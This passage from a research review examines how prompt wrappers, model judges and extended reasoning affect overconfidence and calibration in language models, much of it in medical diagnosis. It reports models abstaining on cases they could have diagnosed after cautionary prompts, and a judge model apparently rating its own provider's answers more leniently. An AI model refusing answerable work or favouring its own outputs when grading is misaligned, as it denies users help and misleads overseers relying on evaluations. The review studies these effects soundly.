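|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Answer accurately and safely | 46.7% |
| Neutral scaffold | Yes | Say whether the information is sufficient, then answer | 37.7% |
| Evidence-sufficiency wrapper | Yes | List present and missing evidence, and avoid a definite answer if the evidence is insufficient | 22.9% |
| Format scaffold | Yes | Commit to a definite answer | 79.8% |

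The cases came from three public collections: questions that physicians had asked while treating patients (Real-POCQi), health conversations (HealthBench) and diagnostic cases (MedRBench). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each answered the 300 cases once with the standard prompt and once with the wrapper, which gave 1,200 pairs of responses. Afrasyab had removed relevant details from 187 of the 300 cases and left 41 complete. Most of the others were health conversations chosen because they were uncertain or needed more context.

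The judge was GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. A response counted as unsafe overconfidence if it gave a definite diagnosis, treatment or plan despite insufficient or contradictory information. According to the paper's introduction, the response also had to contain neither a clear statement of uncertainty nor a request for the missing information. The methods section can be read as counting a response if either was missing, which would hold responses to a much stricter standard.

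Across the 1,200 pairs, the judge found unsafe overconfidence in 49.3% of responses to the standard prompt and 24.7% of responses to the wrapper. In 348 pairs, it found unsafe overconfidence only in the standard response, and in 52 pairs only in the wrapper response.

### The shares of structure and instruction

Afrasyab ran the two scaffolds on 120 of the cases, which gave 480 responses per prompt. The neutral scaffold splits the wrapper's effect on these cases into two steps:

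$$\underbrace{(46.7 - 37.7)}_{\text{structure}} + \underbrace{(37.7 - 22.9)}_{\text{instruction}} = 9.0 + 14.8 = 23.8$$

Structure therefore accounts for about 38% of the effect and the instruction to hold back for about 62%. The 95% intervals are 6.2–11.8 points for structure and 11.6–17.8 points for the instruction, so neither effect is likely to be zero.

This result suggests that both the format and the instructions matter. Rates of unsafe overconfidence ranged from 22.9% to 79.8% across the three prompts with headings, so the instructions made a difference. The format also had an effect, since the neutral scaffold did better than the standard prompt. Telling the model to commit more than cancelled the benefit of the headings, making unsafe overconfidence 33 percentage points more common than it was with no headings.

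The study's other measures suggest that the headings help a model identify missing information and that the instruction makes it more likely to request that information. The judge found that 8% of responses identified removed evidence with the standard prompt, compared with 19% with either the neutral scaffold or the wrapper. Requests for missing information appeared in 11% of responses with the standard prompt, 15% with the neutral scaffold and 64% with the wrapper. The neutral scaffold's rates come from the smaller set of cases. Longer answers don't explain the structural gain, because the median answer was shorter with the neutral scaffold (128 words) than with the standard prompt (143 words).

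The split between format and instructions is less clean than the arithmetic suggests, because the neutral scaffold changes the format but also includes a question about whether the information is sufficient, which is a request for self-assessment. Afrasyab also points out that the two parts must add up to the full effect, because the neutral scaffold's rate cancels out.

A fuller test would include a prompt that tells the model to hold back but imposes no structure. The study's protocol lists an "abstention-allowed control" that might have done this, but the paper reports no results for it. The closest evidence comes from two rewordings of the wrapper, one of them in prose without headings. On 160 pairs from Claude and GPT-5.5, the rewordings reduced unsafe overconfidence by 29.4 and 28.1 points, compared with 29.4 for the original wrapper. The headings are therefore probably unnecessary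 if the prompt still asks for the same steps.

### Experiments with similar controls

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar separation without a model judge. It gave eight models patient descriptions and asked whether each patient met the threshold of a clinical score. One score, CHADS<sub>2</sub>, estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. A total of two means high risk.

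Missing information doesn't always prevent a decision. A patient with a previous stroke already has two points, so the model can answer even if it doesn't know the patient's age. In general, let *S*<sub>min</sub> and *S*<sub>max</sub> be the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow, and let *T* be the threshold. The model should abstain only if

$$S_{\min} < T \leq S_{\max}$$

Watanabe and colleagues used three prompts. The first asked only for a judgment, the second asked the model to reason step by step, and the third was the second plus an instruction to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain. The averages below are calculated from their results for the eight models.

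| Share of correct decisions | Judgment only | Step by step | Step by step, told to abstain when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts could change the result | 45.0% | 55.9% | 64.5% |
| Missing facts could not change the result | 88.4% | 89.8% | 85.5% |

Both parts helped here too. The steps added 10.9 points and the instruction added 8.6. Only the instruction had a downside, which was that models abstained more often when they could have answered. However, much of the gain from the steps came from GPT-5.2, which improved from 11% to 57%. Without that model, the steps added 5.9 points and the instruction 9.9, which is close to Afrasyab's split. Each model's figures are based on a few dozen cases at most.

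Many errors remained even with the third prompt. In 82% of the mistakes that Watanabe and colleagues examined under the step-by-step prompt, the model assumed a plausible value for a missing fact and then reached a definite conclusion. A general instruction to be cautious doesn't include a step for checking whether other values would change the answer.

An experiment by Angelina Hintsanen includes the arm that Afrasyab's study lacks, an instruction without structure. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, 40 of which they should have declined. Telling the models to abstain when evidence was insufficient cut unsupported answers from 30–50% of all questions to 0–6%. As an alternative, Hintsanen put a program between the model and the user. It computed a support deficit

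$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

where *A* is agreement among three repeated answers, *P* is the stability of the answer when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The program blocked any answer with a deficit above 0.55. This left unsupported answers at 18–24%, mainly because it failed on conflicting sources. A model that picked one source and stuck to it looked consistent and well supported, so the program let 70% of the answers to these questions through for the two GPT-4o models.

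Hintsanen concludes that neither method is sufficient alone. But for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, combining them gave the same overall results as the instruction alone, and for GPT-3.5 it fixed only one more question out of 50. The program's advantage was that it blocked none of the ten answerable questions, while the instruction made each GPT-4o model decline one. These results favour the instruction more than the clinical results do, but the program only filters finished answers, so it is a different kind of structure from the steps in a scaffold.

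An experiment on writing computer code found the opposite. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to work like a scientist trying to refute its own hypotheses. One control kept only the prompt's headings, and another replaced the prompt with general advice of the same length. A very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, wrote eight programs for each of 164 problems. At least one program passed the tests on 34.8% of the problems without a special prompt, 56.7% with the full prompt, 56.7% with the headings alone and 54.3% with the general advice. The detailed instructions therefore had no measurable benefit beyond that of the headings.

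This is compatible with the medical results, because an instruction to withhold a diagnosis changes which answers are acceptable, while advice about how to test a program does not. İşcan also measured correctness, not overconfidence. The same comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was uninformative because the model already solved 95.1% of the problems without help.

A scaffold's effect also depends on the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) compares a control prompt with scaffolds that asked models to clarify the request, confirm a plan or verify the answer. Scores from raters who didn't know which scaffold a model had received showed strong effects on Claude Opus 4.7. For GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, the effects were either not significant or impossible to calculate. The study used 12 underspecified requests per scaffold and model, so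 it could easily have missed smaller effects.

### The cost on answerable cases

Afrasyab's main measure counts a refusal to diagnose as safe even when the case contains everything needed for a diagnosis. Afrasyab therefore also compared 330 pairs of responses to complete cases with known diagnoses. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each response was correct. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% with the standard prompt to 50.3% with the wrapper, and abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

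| Model | Unsafe overconfidence, standard / wrapper | Reduction (points) | Change in correct diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% / 15.3% | 43.0 | −7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% / 50.7% | 30.0 | −58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% / 27.0% | 19.3 | −2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% / 5.7% | 6.3 | −10 |

The pooled fall of 30 points is much larger than the average of the four models, which is about 19. Both figures can be right only if Gemini supplied far more than a quarter of the pairs. If its share was *g* and correct diagnoses fell by an average of *c* points for the other three models, then

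$$58g + c\,(1 - g) = 30$$

The paper doesn't give the number of pairs per model, but since *c* must lie between 2 and 10, Gemini's share must have been between 42% and 50%. The pooled figure therefore mostly reflects Gemini, whose correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%, and overstates the drop for the other three models.

The rank correlation between safety gain and accuracy loss across the four models is exactly zero, although Afrasyab says that the loss "inversely tracked" the gain, meaning that models which gained more safety lost less accuracy. Claude had the largest gain and a small loss, but Gemini had the second-largest gain and by far the largest loss. Grok had the smallest gain and the second-largest loss. Afrasyab also describes Gemini's safety gain as small, although it was 30 points on the study's main measure.

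The pooled figures suggest that the extra abstention wasn't very selective. On the main set of cases, the share of responses that GPT-5.4-nano judged to be correct abstentions rose 34 points, from 32.8% to 66.9%. Abstentions on complete cases also rose 34 points. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different judges and different cases, and Gemini dominates the second. GPT-5.5 probably did abstain selectively, since it became safer by the main measure and lost almost no correct diagnoses.

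Other medical studies find the same trade-off. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,048 psychiatric notes. Psychiatrists had decided which notes contained enough information for a diagnosis. When told to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases with insufficient information. The instruction reduced premature diagnoses but also made models abstain too often on cases they could have diagnosed. In a smaller test, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) let models ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. For the Qwen model, these options prevented some wrong decisions but also some right ones.

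Adding an abstain option to a multiple-choice test can by itself lower accuracy. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B answered 47.8% of medical questions correctly without the option and 37.2% with it, abstaining on 22.2%. If its other answers stayed the same, abstaining at random would have lowered accuracy by 0.222 × 47.8 = 10.6 points, which matches the observed drop. With worked examples in the prompt, the model abstained on only 1.3% of questions and accuracy hardly changed.

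### How the grader changes the result

A second judge cut the wrapper's measured benefit almost in half. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same 1,200 pairs with the same rubric and found a reduction of 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Over all 3,534 responses that both judges scored, they agreed on 67%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected from how often each judge uses each label. The judges would have agreed on about 59% of the responses by chance, so kappa was only 0.19, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Almost all the disagreement was in one direction. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 responses unsafe that Sonnet called safe, and Sonnet called 15 unsafe that GPT-5.4-nano called safe.

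Clinicians mostly agreed with Sonnet. In a set chosen to include many disputed responses, two clinicians were able to judge 46 responses that GPT-5.4-nano had labeled unsafe and Sonnet had labeled safe, and they considered all 46 safe. In a separate set of 120 responses, GPT-5.4-nano labeled 44% unsafe, while a majority of the clinicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged all of those, but about 85% of the responses it flagged were false alarms.

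The results on the complete cases suggest the same conclusion. GPT-5.4-nano labeled 64.0% of standard responses to these cases as unsafely overconfident, although the study defines a definite diagnosis as unsafe only if the information is insufficient or contradictory.

False alarms on this scale affect the measured reduction as well as the absolute rates. The set of 120 was balanced across models and prompts. If half of it came from the standard prompt, clinicians could have rated at most about 13% of that prompt's responses unsafe, even if every unsafe response came from it. If the same limit held for all 1,200 pairs, at least 11 points of the 24.7-point reduction would come from responses that clinicians would have considered safe. The wrapper may have made those responses more cautious, but it wouldn't have prevented an unsafe answer.

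The split between structure and instruction is based only on GPT-5.4-nano's scores, since Sonnet didn't score the two scaffolds. Afrasyab argues that a constant bias in the judge would not distort comparisons between prompts, but notes that a bias that varied with the prompt could. Rates ranged from 23% to 80% under identical headings, which is too wide a range for the judge to have been rewarding the headings themselves. But the exact shares of 38% and 62% could change with another judge.

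The clinical review also has weaknesses. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of the disputed responses because they looked automated, with nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90 responses. The other two clinicians left out 21 of the 90 responses, mostly because the responses were cut off or malformed. Both judges had called many of these unsafe, so the clinicians may have rated too few of the worst answers. In another set, chosen to include more unsafe responses, a majority of the clinicians rated only six as unsafe, and at least one clinician rated eight as unsafe. No clinician checked the accuracy figures, including Gemini's large drop. Afrasyab is the study's only author and founded Kinvectum AB, the healthcare company that funded the study. Afrasyab reports that the company has no ties to the model providers.

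Model judges can also be too lenient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. Four model judges and two independent clinicians then assessed whether responses dealt appropriately with the missing information. On a sample of 50 responses, the model judges approved 66–84%, while the stricter clinician approved 52% and the other 70%. A developer therefore can't correct for a model judge's errors by assuming it is always too strict or always too lenient.

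That study also found signs that judges favour models from their own provider. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own responses as overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them as overconfident. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After Afrasyab adjusted for this, GPT-5.5's estimated favouritism towards itself was about 10 points and no longer clearly different from zero.

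Averaging several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues that disagreement about clinical safety is systematic, not random, so an average can be worse than the best single judge. Averaging the two judges in the wrapper study would give a reduction of 18.9 points, even though clinicians sided with the same judge on every dispute they could settle.

How answers are scored can affect whether cautious advice counts as safe. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four emergency cases of asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Given the same patient messages, the models recommended too little urgency in 21% of responses when they had to choose one of four letters and in 50% when they answered freely. Two model judges converted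 the free answers into letters, and they had put every free answer marked as not urgent enough into the category for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Many of the free answers set a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high.

That benchmark counted such an answer as a failure, while the evidence-sufficiency study would probably have credited it for requesting a reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that their design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. Their study still shows why a forced commitment can look safer in one test and far more dangerous in another.

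Even a judge that agreed perfectly with clinicians would not measure calibration, which compares confidence with how often answers are correct. The judge assesses whether an answer is too definite for the available evidence, so it would label a lucky guess on an incomplete case unsafe and a wrong answer with a clear warning safe. Researchers can't calculate ECE from these labels without a confidence level for each answer. A model that refused every case would show no unsafe overconfidence, but researchers couldn't tell from its refusals which diagnoses it could have got right.

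## Whether more reasoning reduces overconfidence

Structural methods assume that a model rates its answers more accurately after doing more work on them. Chain of thought is the most common way to make it do more work. This could help if the model comes across a reason to doubt its answer, but it could also hurt, because the confidence rating then depends partly on whatever the model has written in favour of a wrong answer. In the SteerConf experiments, chain of thought lowered ECE under the ordinary prompt for all three models, but none of them was a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to write long chains of thought in which they try alternatives, check results and revise earlier steps.

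### Reasoning models compared with chat models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open-weight reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with chat models from the same four families. Each model worked out an answer, reasoned about its confidence and chose one of ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Two of the six question sets tested factual recall, and four came from hard multiple-choice exams. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. The table shows results for three of the model pairs on the factual questions.

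| Chat / reasoning model | Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill-Qwen | GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: accuracy | 71.8% / 72.7% | 81.4% / 82.4% | 71.5% / 68.7% |
| TriviaQA: ECE | 0.129 / 0.042 | 0.084 / 0.029 | 0.130 / 0.104 |
| TriviaQA: AUROC | 0.769 / 0.782 | 0.675 / 0.777 | 0.749 / 0.763 |
| NonambigQA: accuracy | 51.7% / 49.1% | 64.0% / 57.0% | 51.1% / 45.2% |
| NonambigQA: ECE | 0.297 / 0.195 | 0.246 / 0.209 | 0.302 / 0.288 |
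| NonambigQA: AUROC | 0.720 / 0.749 | 0.643 / 0.721 | 0.721 / 0.743 |

This is good evidence that reasoning improves calibration, because ECE and AUROC both improved while accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the better calibration.

The count of 33 is less reliable. Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have published results that are identical to three decimals on all six question sets, so one set is probably a copying error. Without these two models, the count is 21 of 24. The error matters because comparing Qwen3 with and without long reasoning would have been the cleanest test.

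Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models at eleven points in their reasoning, from start to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. Calibration mostly improved steadily in the reasoning models but not in the chat models. R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.689 without reasoning to 0.782 with full reasoning on TriviaQA, and from 0.618 to 0.749 on NonambigQA, while its accuracy improved by only about three points.

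### More reasoning in the same model

Reasoning models can still be badly overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five question sets and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Their stated confidence was often above 85% even when their answers were wrong. Calibration was especially poor on SimpleQA, where all four models answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly.

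Much of the variation in ECE between question sets came from differences in accuracy. If a model always states the same high confidence, like the one in the leaderboard example, its ECE falls by the same amount as its accuracy rises, so the correlation between the two is −1. Mei and colleagues found a correlation of −1 for Gemini and nearly −1 for R1 and o3-mini. Claude's was −0.69, which suggests it adjusted its confidence more to the difficulty of the questions.

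They then ran o3-mini and Claude with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. The abstract says that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but the paper's results are more mixed. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about five points, about half as much as accuracy. On SimpleQA, more reasoning barely improved accuracy, and ECE increased.

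Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning level. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose from low to high reasoning by about 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Extra reasoning can therefore make a model more confident in a wrong answer. Confidence may still be just as useful for finding errors, because confidence in right answers may have risen by the same amount. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

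Yoon and colleagues similarly found that making models reason past their normal stopping point, by adding the word "Wait" to the end of the reasoning, did not reliably improve calibration.

### Calibration drift and hypothesis lock-in

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that as a model reasons more, its calibration error first falls because it corrects simple mistakes, then rises beyond some critical amount of reasoning.

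Their hypothesis lock-in model has three steps. The model settles on a first guess, writes reasoning that depends on that guess, and then rates its confidence by how consistent the reasoning is. Each supporting sentence makes further supporting sentences more likely, so confidence grows with length whether or not the guess was right. If a share *ε* of first guesses is wrong and the model never changes its mind, accuracy stays at 1 − *ε*. With average confidence Conf(*B*) after an amount of reasoning *B*, overconfidence is

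$$\text{OG}(B) = \text{Conf}(B) - (1 - \varepsilon)$$

which can only grow as the reasoning gets longer.

To test this, they wrote 47 trap questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. It reaches the top on day 8, but its net gain of 1 metre a day suggests day 10. They gave the questions to Llama 3.1 8B with four different instructions: answer directly, reason for two or three sentences, work step by step, and explore several approaches and check the result. Average confidence in the table is calculated from accuracy and overconfidence.

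| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 | 0.015 |

Hiremath and Hiremath cite the rise in ECE under light reasoning as partial support for their account. But the reported ECEs can't be right if they come from the same answers as the other columns, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. With heavy reasoning, ECE would have to be at least 0.245.

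The gap between confidence and accuracy gives almost the opposite result. Reasoning halved overconfidence because accuracy rose by 27 or 28 points in the best cases while confidence stayed near the top of the scale. Overconfidence increased only from light to medium reasoning, and with about 40–50 usable answers per condition, that increase could easily be chance. Even the reported ECE is lowest with the most reasoning, where the theory predicts a high value.

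The sample has other problems. Only 42% of all responses contained an answer and a confidence that a program could read, and the rest included refusals and phrases such as "moderately confident". Dropping those responses may have made the model look more confident than it was. Hiremath and Hiremath also tested Llama 3.3 70B, but only without reasoning. They acknowledge these limits and call the evidence preliminary.

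They also propose a stopping rule, CABStop, which they did not test. At regular intervals, a program asks for the model's current confidence *p̂<sub>t</sub>* and estimates its accuracy *α̂<sub>t</sub>*, for example from how often five continuations of the reasoning agree. It stops the reasoning when

$$\hat{p}_t - \hat{\alpha}_t > \delta$$

with 0.10 as the suggested value of *δ*. In their own experiment, the 8B model's overconfidence was above 24 points with every amount of reasoning. With an accurate estimate of *α̂<sub>t</sub>*, the rule would therefore usually have stopped the model at the first check, although stopping doesn't correct the stated confidence. The rule also fails when all five continuations agree on the same wrong answer. A developer who has a good estimate of accuracy could simply report it in place of the model's own confidence.

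### Questions with several correct answers

If models settle on answers too early, this should be clearest in tasks that require many answers. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, gave models two such tasks. One asked for every course timetable that met a set of constraints, and the other for every subset of a list of integers that added up to a target. The researchers used programs to find all the solutions beforehand, so they could measure recall, the share of all solutions that a model found. They compared recall with the confidence the model stated after answering.

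One study compared short chains of thought from Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini with long ones from Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. On the timetabling task, expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.78 for every model with short reasoning. Long reasoning lowered ECE in all three families, to below 0.10 for o4-mini, but it remained above 0.56 for the open-weight models. Long reasoning also improved recall. When asked to reconsider, the models with short reasoning found almost no new solutions.

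Confidence was also lower when chains of thought were longer, the opposite of what lock-in predicts. This may be partly because harder problems lead to longer reasoning, but long-reasoning models did lower their confidence as problems became harder, while short-reasoning models stayed confident as their recall dropped.

Guan and colleagues attribute the remaining overconfidence to "cognitive rigidity", in which a model commits too early to a few lines of thought. As evidence, they report that attention in Qwen3-8B's middle layers was spread more widely during long reasoning than short reasoning. This is weak support, since attention can also spread more widely because the text is longer.

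Some of the measured overconfidence may come from how models interpreted the confidence question. On the subset task, Qwen3-8B with long reasoning had a recall of 21.2% and an ECE of 0.683, so its average confidence was at most about 90%. But 86.0% of the solutions it listed were correct. If its confidence referred to the solutions it had listed, and not to whether it had found them all, it may have been fairly well calibrated. That can't explain the timetabling results, where only 54.9% of its listed solutions were correct and its confidence could have been as high as 87%.

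Combining many attempts worked better than a single long attempt. Guan and colleagues pooled the solutions from 32 attempts and weighted confidence by how often each solution appeared. Recall on timetabling rose from 10.0% to 49.6%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.772 to 0.643.

### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they changed different things.

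| Study | What changed | Confidence format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Chat or reasoning model, about 32 billion parameters | Ten labelled ranges | ECE and AUROC improved |
| Mei and colleagues | Amount of reasoning in o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0–100 | ECE improved on average but worsened on SimpleQA |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Instructions about reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B | 0–1, asked after the answer | Overconfidence halved, confidence barely changed |
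| Guan and colleagues | Short or long reasoning, three model families | 0–100, asked after the answer | ECE against recall improved but often stayed high |

The conflict may have more to do with model size than with the confidence format. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning grew with size, and Hiremath and Hiremath's evidence on longer reasoning comes from a much smaller model. The confidence format probably isn't the main reason, because Yoon and colleagues also tried plain numbers and verbal labels without numbers, and reasoning models still did better.

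The effect of more reasoning also depends on how much the model already does. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, going from little reasoning to a model's normal amount brought clear gains, but forcing more reasoning after that brought no reliable gain. Mei and colleagues started from models that were already reasoning, so they may have measured a range where the benefits are smaller.

Whether more reasoning reduces overconfidence probably depends most on whether reasoning can produce the answer. On a science problem, extra steps can turn a wrong answer into a right one, which brings accuracy closer to an already high confidence. On an obscure factual question, a model that doesn't know the answer can't derive it, and more reasoning may only add support for its guess. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen rarely gave a confidence below 55%. A model that never went below 55% would be at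 least 15 points overconfident if it got 40% of the questions right, however long it reasoned.

However, reasoning improved calibration on two other factual benchmarks, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. SimpleQA is harder, partly because its makers chose questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly at least once. Developers therefore need to test reasoning levels on questions like those their users will ask. They should also measure AUROC, because the evidence that extra reasoning does harm comes almost entirely from average confidence.

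### Asking a model to examine its reasoning

A model could also spend the extra computation on criticising its first attempt. Mei and colleagues gave a model's answer and reasoning to the same model in a new session and asked it to rate its confidence again, without letting it change the answer. They asked the model to think about the reasoning in a neutral prompt, and to identify flaws in the reasoning in a critical one. A third prompt was also critical but left out the original confidence.

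In one example, a model dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the correct year was 1969. After looking for flaws, it noted that the reasoning relied on guesses about biography and lowered its confidence to 20%.

Averaged over three models and three difficult question sets, the neutral prompt raised expected calibration error slightly, and both critical prompts lowered it. The improvement came from o3-mini and R1, especially on SimpleQA, while Claude became more overconfident. On a chemistry question that both o3-mini and Claude got wrong, o3-mini's confidence fell from 95% to 75% or 80% under the critical prompts. Claude's rose from 90% to 95% under all three prompts because it treated its mistaken reasoning as support for its answer.

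The prompts described the reasoning as another model's work. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiments, presenting an answer as the user's was enough to lower confidence. Attribution can't be the whole explanation here, because the neutral prompt also attributed the reasoning to another model and didn't help. The request to identify flaws seems to have made the difference. Asking for flaws implies that there are some, so it might lower confidence in sound answers too, and the version without the original confidence slightly worsened ECE on an easier question set. Without AUROC, it's unclear whether the request improved error detection or just lowered confidence across all answers.

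Mei and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models respond less to prompt engineering than other models do. They compared a basic prompt with prompts that asked for step-by-step analysis, a confidence at each step, or five guesses with a confidence for each. On average, accuracy and calibration hardly differed between the prompts. Asking for steps probably made little difference because reasoning models already work that way. Asking for five guesses, however, lowered ECE for three models and worsened both accuracy and calibration for Claude. The study tested only reasoning models, so its comparison with other models relies on earlier work.

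None of the four prompts included an instruction to be cautious, so the finding doesn't show that reasoning models ignore such instructions. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, withheld many more answers when the I-CALM prompt specified payoffs for abstaining.

Prompts may help chat models more. Yoon and colleagues showed three chat models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked them to reason in a similar way. Averaged over the models and the two factual question sets, ECE fell from 0.229 to 0.148 and AUROC rose from 0.660 to 0.758. However, the comparison prompt was weak. The same models had already reached an ECE of 0.198 and an AUROC of 0.713 with the prompt from the main experiment. Compared with that prompt, the examples still improved both measures, but AUROC rose by only about half as much.

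### Wording inside the reasoning

Yoon and colleagues tried to separate the effects of hedges in a model's reasoning from the effects of its steps. They removed one element at a time from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had the model answer again from the edited text. GPT-4.1 made the more difficult edits. In one version, it removed or rephrased hedges such as "maybe" while keeping the content. In another, it cut alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

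| ECE / AUROC | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.195 / 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 / 0.763 | 0.187 / 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 / 0.837 | 0.262 / 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 / 0.734 | 0.341 / 0.728 |
| No reasoning at all | 0.150 / 0.689 | 0.359 / 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives from the reasoning made the model more overconfident and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Removing the hedges also made it more overconfident, but better at telling them apart. Without the hedges, it rated its confidence in almost every TriviaQA answer at either 95% or 65%. Most of the answers rated 95% were right, and most of those rated 65% were wrong.

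Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the use of only two ratings. But merging several ratings into one can't by itself raise AUROC unless the finer distinctions were worse than chance. It seems more likely that the hedges had lowered confidence on some right answers that the model would otherwise have rated highly. In this test, hedges inside the reasoning lowered average confidence without improving the ranking of answers, much as a general request for caution does.

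Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for phrases that affect confidence, using nine models and about 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each piece of reasoning, they added "So, the answer is" and measured the probability the model gave to its chosen option. Because they measured confidence from token probabilities, the results may not apply to percentages that models state.

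They split the reasoning into n-grams, which are sequences of one to five words, and fitted a linear regression to predict confidence from how often each sequence appeared. For reasoning text *i*, let *y<sub>i</sub>* be the confidence and **f**<sub>i</sub> the list of counts. The method, called Lasso, chooses the weights *β* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( y_i - \frac{\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \beta}{\lVert \mathbf{f}_i \rVert_2} \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

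where *D* is the number of texts. The last term penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, which leaves a shorter list of influential phrases. Dividing by the length of **f**<sub>i</sub> keeps long texts from dominating.

In the R1 model based on Llama, "wait", "hmm" and "option" were associated with higher confidence, while "perhaps" and "mistake" were associated with lower confidence. Some of these associations clearly reflect the subject of the question. For example, "km upstream" was associated with low confidence in the R1 model based on Qwen, probably because it appears in difficult arithmetic problems. The same phrase could also be associated with higher confidence in one model and lower confidence in another.

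To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence. In a further test, they told it to use such phrases.

| Ordinary / phrases banned / phrases encouraged | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 / 0.318 / 0.312 | 0.502 / 0.510 / 0.542 | 62.7 / 63.0 / 61.6 |
| R1 Llama | 0.245 / 0.079 / 0.267 | 0.691 / 0.528 / 0.728 | 62.0 / 25.1 / 48.8 |
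| Qwen3 | 0.198 / 0.166 / 0.167 | 0.604 / 0.566 / 0.566 | 75.9 / 82.6 / 81.5 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 / 0.334 / 0.409 | 0.517 / 0.637 / 0.544 | 51.0 / 55.3 / 49.6 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199 / 0.194 / 0.209 | 0.562 / 0.689 / 0.672 | 79.5 / 73.4 / 71.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.191 / 0.191 / 0.197 | 0.532 / 0.546 / 0.526 | 78.3 / 79.5 / 79.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 / 0.146 / 0.148 | 0.733 / 0.599 / 0.522 | 38.2 / 28.2 / 24.0 |
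| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 / 0.205 / 0.245 | 0.587 / 0.777 / 0.600 | 27.4 / 50.1 / 29.7 |
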